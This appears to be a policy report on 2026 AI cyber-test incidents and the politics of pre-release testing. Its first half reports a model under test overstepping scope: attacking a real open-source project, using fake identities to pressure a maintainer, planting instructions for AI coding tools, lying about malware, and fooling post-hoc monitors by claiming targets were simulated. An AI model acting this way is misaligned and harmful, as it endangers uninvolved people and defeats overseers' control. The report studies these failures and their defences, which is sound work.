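Mythos 5 acted outside the limits of the test in about a fifth of its runs. That rate is a poor guide to how often it would do so elsewhere, partly because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind. OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public. The usual calculations for repeated attempts assume that the attempts are independent, and open internet access made that assumption false.

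### The attempt on a real project

In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that the intended victim relies on. Its target was a public project, which it seems to have mistaken for one connected to the exercise. It proposed a malicious change, researched the project's maintainers, and used invented identities to press one of them to approve the change. It also sent harmful files to real people and planted instructions meant for AI coding tools. When someone warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it and used a second false identity to support the denial.

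A human maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. A suspicious member of the public ran the code in an isolated environment, to which the agent briefly had access. AISI acknowledged that in several cases the agent's attempts failed only because people were vigilant. The agent had time to argue with the stranger's warning, so the warning came before AISI stopped the run.

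Although AISI had not instructed the agent to deceive anyone, it had made several mistakes. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt made the task appear unsolvable to the agent within the permitted scope. This does not fully explain the behaviour, because in other runs the agent had the instructions it needed and still went out of bounds. The prompt named the networks the agent was allowed to attack and several systems it was not, but nobody had told the agent what it was allowed to do on the internet.

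Willison was surprised that the institute had not restricted the agents' network access and found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given that the filters were off too. AISI said in its own report that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and had been too slow to reconsider. Its cheating study had already given it a good reason to reconsider the risk.

### Incidents in Irregular's test environment

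On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cyber tests. Anthropic found the three incidents by reviewing 141,006 runs, and all of them involved an environment run by Irregular. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. OpenAI reported a similar case in Irregular's environment, in which its model attacked a real website whose name happened to match that of a fictional target.

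These incidents had worse direct consequences than the one at UK AISI. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public repository of Python packages, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's database. But Anthropic found no attempt in these runs to hide evidence or coordinate with other agents, both of which happened in UK AISI's tests.

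Finding such cases afterwards is difficult. Anthropic's first review missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access, and the company found a fourth incident only in August, while gathering material for METR to investigate. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

### New rules for outside testers

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models after the incidents, and had resumed them by 31 August. It asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to accept a set of practices described in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

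By default, a cyber test now has to run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no outside connection except to the model. Before the test, evaluators should have the model look for ways out of the sandbox under close supervision. They should also confirm that the challenge can be solved. During the test, a monitor given the permitted scope should track the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model leaves that scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the run.

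Evaluators can still ask for internet access. Anthropic will then work with them to decide whether they could reliably detect and stop a model that went beyond the limits of the test. This condition is sensible, but it gives Anthropic a say in how outside evaluators test its model, which the evaluators had tried to decide for themselves.

UK AISI had announced similar changes in August. It promised finer control over which parts of the internet an agent can reach, monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. It would also require staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. On 1 October AISI published an update on these measures and the remaining work, and by 23 October open internet access was no longer standard in its cyber tests. AISI (2026) wrote that month that a test environment has to prevent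 harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

### Why Mythos 5 carried on

During the attacks, Mythos 5 often wrote in its reasoning that the people and systems it was targeting were simulated. If it believed this, the failure was mainly in the test design. In July Anthropic took roughly that view of the incidents in Irregular's environment, but it later withdrew the claim, saying it had relied too heavily on the model's statements about its own beliefs.

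Anthropic changed its mind after restarting Mythos 5 from points in the transcript and altering the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the setting was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When researchers showed it single outputs from the incident without the earlier context, it was much more likely to recognise that they came from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, and was willing to risk harm to finish the task.

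UK AISI separately studied the attack in its own tests and reached a similar view on 23 October. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated replications of the evaluation. Mythos 5 again said that its targets were part of the exercise and gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

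Anthropic found in tests that monitors that review a model's reasoning after a run would have missed the attack through the Python store, because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught the behaviour reliably.

Newer models took a severely harmful action less often in a simulated task that had no permitted solution. Mythos 5 did so about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic later decided not to submit to UK AISI before release. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the setting was simulated, which was true in this case. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from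 the models' awareness of being tested.

### The simulations of GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI turned the incident into a test that puts no outsiders at risk, and ran it on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September. Other language models simulate the internet by writing the response to every command, inventing websites, project maintainers and replies from GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code. The tested model faces a difficult cyber challenge that earlier attempts have failed to solve, and internet access appears to have been left on by accident.

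Astra carried out supply-chain attacks in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent, when the instructions did not mention whether internet access was in scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes some attacks in which the model made useful contributions to a simulated project to build trust before trying to get malicious code accepted. When the testers ruled out internet access more explicitly in the instructions, it carried out attacks in 2 of 500 runs.

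In a group of runs chosen as more likely to produce actions outside the test's limits, the model always considered those limits in its reasoning. It often asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages, even when it had recognised them as automated.

Astra also frequently considered that the setting might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly identified a simulation, the 12 per cent is much weaker evidence about real systems. The institute was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card. Järviniemi and colleagues later advised evaluators to treat such attacks as important evidence even when the model describes the setting as fake. That seems right, because Mythos 5 had also described its setting as fake while attacking real people. However, a rate measured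 in a scenario built to provoke attacks cannot predict how often they would happen in ordinary use.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) presents Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and does not mention the institute's result. Later that month, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

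The two findings come from different tests. In one of OpenAI's, engineers placed a tempting but forbidden target near a very hard hacking problem. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the target in 55.4 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautioned that this test covered only two planted services. Training a model to leave test equipment alone may not teach it to leave an open-source project alone, so the institute's result is a reason to doubt the broad claim in OpenAI's overview. OpenAI deserves credit for printing the institute's result in the full card.

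### Realistic conditions and containment

Realistic conditions helped to reveal this behaviour. Anthropic's tests before release had not shown that Mythos 5 could act so badly, because none had combined mixed signals about whether the setting was real with a task that had no permitted solution. The incidents combined the two by accident. Once researchers knew what to look for, they could reproduce the behaviour in simulations and vary one detail at a time, so open access was more useful for discovering the problem than for studying it.

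The case for open internet access in tests of hacking ability is weaker than it looks. If agents need to download tools, testers can put the tools in the sandbox or allow connections only to a few approved sites. The tests would lose some realism, since a criminal's agent could read about a newly published flaw or rent a server. But AISI's incident report does not say how much open access raises a model's score, so outsiders cannot judge what the institute would lose by restricting it. Open access can also make a model look more capable than it is, because searching for solutions was a common way to cheat.

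Containing a model in an artificial setting may also help it recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research found that Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. Apollo had three days for its tests and, according to OpenAI, does not consider low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions substantial evidence about the model either way. In April, AISI had described an agent in one of its sandboxes that worked out which organisation was testing it and inferred the identity of a human operator, despite initial countermeasures.

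Good behaviour in a sealed test is therefore weaker evidence than bad behaviour. Even so, a closed network is the right default, because developers and testers can accept risks for themselves but the maintainers of an open-source project never agreed to take part. When a question requires the live internet, testers can open specific connections, monitor them, and report what the restrictions may have hidden.

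### What an agreed scope has to specify

The scope of a test has to cover everything the agent can reach. A list of targets is no longer enough, since UK AISI's prompt already had one. If an agent may download tools, its instructions should specify where from, and whether it may also open accounts, post material or contact people. Anthropic wants testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment, because a claim can turn out to be false. This happened in Irregular's tests, and the false claim gave the model a reason to think that the websites it reached were fake.

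An agent also needs a permitted way to give up. In the fourth incident that Anthropic found, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. The instructions should tell the agent to stop and report if it cannot find a solution within the scope, and the software should let it do so.

Clearly worded instructions help a great deal but cannot replace a closed network. In simulation, Astra attacked outsiders in 2 of every 500 runs under the stricter instructions. At that rate, if runs are independent, the chance of at least one attack in 122 runs is 1 − (498/500)^122, or about 39 per cent. In a large programme of tests, at least one attack would be very likely.

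Some terms of a test belong in the agreement between the tester and the developer, which the model never sees. After the incidents, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on scope with outside testers, how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and what it expects on credentials, monitoring and when to stop a test. It also wanted clearer arrangements for reporting incidents. UK AISI detected the attack on 28 July and told OpenAI on 3 August that one of its models was involved. A fixed deadline for telling developers and anyone the agents had targeted would let them check their systems sooner.

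## May to November 2026: who gets to test first, and whether testing should be compulsory

In 2026 CAISI and UK AISI still relied on voluntary agreements, but the US government became much more interested in testing. In September it asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI new models until US agencies had tested them.

### The May agreements and the June order

On 5 May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed theirs in August 2024. NIST reported that CAISI had since renegotiated those earlier partnerships to follow the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The new agreements cover tests before and after release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), developers "may" supply versions with reduced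 or removed safeguards, which leaves the decision to them. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

Four weeks later, on 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework for access to the strongest models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before they plan to release them to other "trusted partners". The government and the developer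 choose these partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still be within the order's wording. The period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before public release, though several news reports described the 30 days as running up to public release. The testing provisions cover only cyber abilities, not biological weapons, sabotage by the model or the strength of safeguards, which CAISI and UK AISI have tested under their own agreements.

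The order also rules out using these provisions to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A draft from May already ruled out licensing, Tech Policy Press reported, though some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines in the United States. The draft allowed up to 90 days of access, compared with 30 in the final order. The law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* concluded that the government had no veto and that developers kept control of their release dates.

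That is a fair reading of the order, but the government has other powers. In June it put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took both models off the market, and then worked with the company on the models' security before they returned. Forlini (2026) reports this in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, and adds that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6 on 9 July. Companies will consider Anthropic's experience when deciding whether to join a voluntary scheme.

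The order gave CAISI a smaller role than its May agreements might have suggested. The commerce secretary, acting through the head of NIST, is only consulted on the tests. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials had also told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they put the order into effect. CAISI still published assessments of two Chinese models in July, so any pause seems to have affected mainly American ones.

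### A framework the public cannot read

On 3 August a White House official said that the cyber tests were final but did not explain how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The next day officials went through the framework with companies including Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Only participating companies would see the details, according to Axios (2026, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. By early September federal agencies faced a lawsuit linked to the framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released the framework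 (2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

Test questions need to stay secret, but the government could still publish how long a review normally takes, who qualifies as a trusted partner and what happens after a worrying result. The Next Web argued that secret thresholds and a preview period together create a de facto gate that companies cannot publicly challenge. Outsiders cannot tell how strict the gate is, or whether a review under the framework has ever delayed a launch.

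The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The federation proposes giving the assessment to federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. This would take more time and money, but it would allow a second opinion without making the tests public.

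It was also unclear whether an allied government could be a trusted partner. When Axios asked in August, the White House declined to comment and the British government did not reply.

### Britain loses early access and gets it back

In September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations without letting UK AISI test it first. People who spoke to the Financial Times said the decision caused concern in the British government and at the institute. eWeek pointed out that Anthropic had also restricted the previous model, Mythos 5, to American organisations but had let UK AISI test it. Mythos 5.1 shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1, which is generally available, so the institute could study Fable 5.1 as a customer. However, that version blocks some of the sensitive cyber and biology work that government testers most want to examine.

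On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. An unnamed American official said the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

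If so, the policy had not always kept the British out, since UK AISI had tested Mythos 5 and had results on GPT-6 Astra in time for OpenAI's system card. American agencies may have tested those models first and still left the British enough time. But if the Americans used their full 30 days and the British then needed two weeks for a standard test, a company would have to finish its model more than six weeks before launch or release it without a British test.

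On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn the request. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) described this as a softer American stance on international safety work. Two days earlier, the president's AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the change on 12 October. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that he had lobbied for it and was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models. Asked if the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on another's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

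*Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 at least two weeks before the first report, so the practical gap was longer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November that the institute could no longer take early access for granted. They want it to develop work that depends less on access, such as helping British testing firms grow and researching ways to verify what AI agents do. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew.

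### What a late start costs a red team

Suppose testers need a week to attack a model's safeguards and the developer needs a week to repair them. Testers who receive the model six weeks before launch can complete three rounds, using the second and third to check whether earlier repairs worked. With two weeks, they can complete one round, and nobody checks the repair before launch. If they start on launch day, the public can use the model while testers are still looking for its first weakness.

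Real engagements have varied about this much, from the four rounds of testing on ChatGPT Agent's safeguards to the test of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI launched before UK AISI could verify the repair. Changing the architecture of safeguards can also take far more than a week, so if a tester finds a structural weakness just before launch, the company has too little time to fix it on schedule.

Testers who start late also lose most of their influence over the launch. They never had a veto, but before a release the company can weigh their findings when it decides whether to go ahead. Once customers have begun to rely on the model, acting on the findings could mean withdrawing or restricting it, which is more expensive and more embarrassing.

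Testing after release can still be very useful, as CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent showed, and late testers know that they have the same version as the public. Testing at both stages is best, but only early testing can delay a launch that should not go ahead.

### Open-weight models and Kimi K3

Institutes do not need a developer's permission to test an open-weight model once its weights are public, and they can take as long as they like. UK AISI and CAISI published joint results on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 23 July, a week after its release and four days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, they could run only some of their cyber tests.

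*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model for hacking in June, and with the leading American models. In the first test, ExploitBench, a model receives a known vulnerability in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and tries to turn it into a working attack. The second test was The Last Ones, the simulated company network that UK AISI had used in the spring.

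| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | – |
| ExploitBench, full control of the target, out of 41 tasks | – | 0 | 20 on average |
| The Last Ones, average progress through 32 steps | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones, complete attacks in ten attempts | – | 1 | 6 and 7 (the two best) |

Kimi K3 was clearly weaker than the best American models, but it finished the simulated attack once, three months after Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access. As in the spring, the simulated network had no active defenders.

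Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, so the table compares the models' abilities, not how easily the public could misuse them. Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, as TechInformed reported, so anyone with suitable computers can now run the model without Moonshot's supervision.

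The AI Security Institute found that summer that open models' cyber abilities lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The size of the gap depends on the test. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated GLM-5.2's cyber abilities as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, but on The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps, while Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 in the spring.

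The institutes could name Kimi K3, compare it with a rival and publish scores within a week, whereas CAISI published no scores for GPT-5.5. But the testers could do much less to make Kimi K3 safer, because Moonshot cannot fix copies that other people have downloaded.

### What European and American law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some red-teaming compulsory. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that covers the most capable models, to evaluate them, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model". A company can use its own staff for this testing.

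The commitment to use outsiders is in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused. Signatories must test the model themselves and also ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test it for systemic risks. These evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and suitable security, and must agree to protect any commercial secrets they see.

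A signatory can skip outside evaluation of a risk if its model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. This exemption could cover many minor updates, and the developer is the first to judge whether it applies. A signatory can also skip outside evaluation if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not appoint one, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Signatories also commit to giving some independent evaluators free access to the model after its release, including access to a version with the fewest safeguards.

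The code would not have helped UK AISI in September, because developers can choose a private firm as their evaluator. The Act also applies only to models on the European market, and Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, their approach to "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks". When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and report "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by reporting that it used none. The law does not require developers to disclose how long outside evaluators had to test a model or which version they tested. The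 state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) writes that New York has a similar law and that Illinois went further by requiring independent verification of key disclosures. This verification seems closer to an audit than to red-teaming, because an auditor can confirm that a company followed its own procedures without trying to break the model.

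### The case for voluntary cooperation

Supporters of voluntary testing can point to access that legislators would have struggled to specify in advance. In 2025, for example, testers could see Anthropic's classifier scores and read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitor. Such help depends on engineers who want the testers to succeed. If testers could block a launch, a company might give them only what the law required and send every other question to its lawyers.

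The 2025 collaborations are good evidence that voluntary access can be deep. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through its pre-release tests. But there is little evidence that compulsion would make access shallower, since no law has yet made these companies give a Western government this kind of access. A law could also set a minimum and leave companies free to offer more.

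Voluntary access is weak because a company can withdraw it at any time without explaining why. UK AISI publicly reported Mythos 5's attack on a real software project only weeks before Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Nothing published links the two events, and the White House's request is a more likely explanation. But the institute's staff now know they can lose access soon after an embarrassing report, whatever the reason, and this could make them more cautious about publishing the next one.

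### The case for compulsory testing

The strongest argument for a law requiring tests is that the company currently decides whether outsiders test its model, for how long, and whether a bad result matters. Competition gives it a reason to launch quickly, while people who never agreed to the risk may bear much of the harm. Some were already harmed in 2026, when models under test broke into real companies' systems. A law would apply equally to every competitor, so a careful company would not lose time to a careless one.

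British politicians have been making parts of this case since 2024. That year a committee of MPs asked the next government to identify any developers that had refused early access (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). In a parliamentary debate, a speaker called for "a strengthened statutory remit" for the institute and regretted that the government would introduce no AI bill in that session (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Debate*, 2025). Ministers had replied to a question about giving the institute binding powers by saying that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The government has since become more open to the idea. Narayan said it would consider regulation to force testing before deployment if that seemed useful (IT Pro, *Reports*). In October 2026, Butcher reported that Britain was preparing to call for international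 regulation (*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

OpenAI supports part of this programme. Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, wants Congress to require independent audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections, in addition to testing led by the federal government. He does not propose giving the testers power to stop a launch.

The events of 2026 support compulsory access. For example, a short legal waiting period would have given UK AISI time to check OpenAI's repair to GPT-5.5. The June export controls show that a government can make a company strengthen its security before a model returns to the market. But they are a poor template for a testing law, because the government used a tool designed for trade and published little about its reasons.

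A law that requires certain test results would be harder to write than one that requires certain procedures. By late 2025 UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested, so a ban on releasing models with universal jailbreaks would have blocked all of those systems. A rule that safeguards must resist attack for a minimum number of hours would need agreement on the number, and a single search for jailbreaks measures resistance very imprecisely. A law could more easily require a minimum period of access for testers, a written answer to every serious finding and a retest of each fix before launch. Someone would still need the power to delay a release in an extreme case, and a court would need to be able to review that decision.

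A testing law would also cost money, since requiring developers to submit models would achieve little if the government lacked the staff to test them. A British or American law could also do little about a foreign developer that publishes a model's weights, because anyone could copy them before a regulator acted.

### The case for testing at home first

A model that can find unknown software flaws is sensitive, and each additional organisation that holds it before release is another place from which it could leak. The developer's own government can also do things that a foreign one cannot. American agencies can compare a model's abilities with classified information about threats to the United States, patch federal systems before others learn what the model can do, and use legal powers over a company based there. American voters also know whom to hold responsible if something goes wrong.

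The executive order gives this argument some support, because it links early access to defending government systems and critical infrastructure. UK AISI also lost control of its test agents in July, which gives a developer or its government reason to ask how a foreign tester will contain a model. But the American official who defended the September request cited no leak from the British institute, and the administration dropped the request within weeks. This suggests that the administration did not consider the British tests a serious danger, although diplomacy may have mattered more than any assessment of the risk.

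American tests also only partly replace British ones. The order's framework covers only hacking, and its results may stay secret even from allies. UK AISI has a much larger budget than CAISI and publishes much more about American models. A model released in the United States soon affects people in other countries, whose governments have their own networks to defend and may want to prepare before the launch.

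Neither government has to wait for the other. The two institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 jointly in 2024 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. If the White House is worried about leaks, it could ask that British testers work on the developer's computers under agreed security rules, and both teams could start on the same day.
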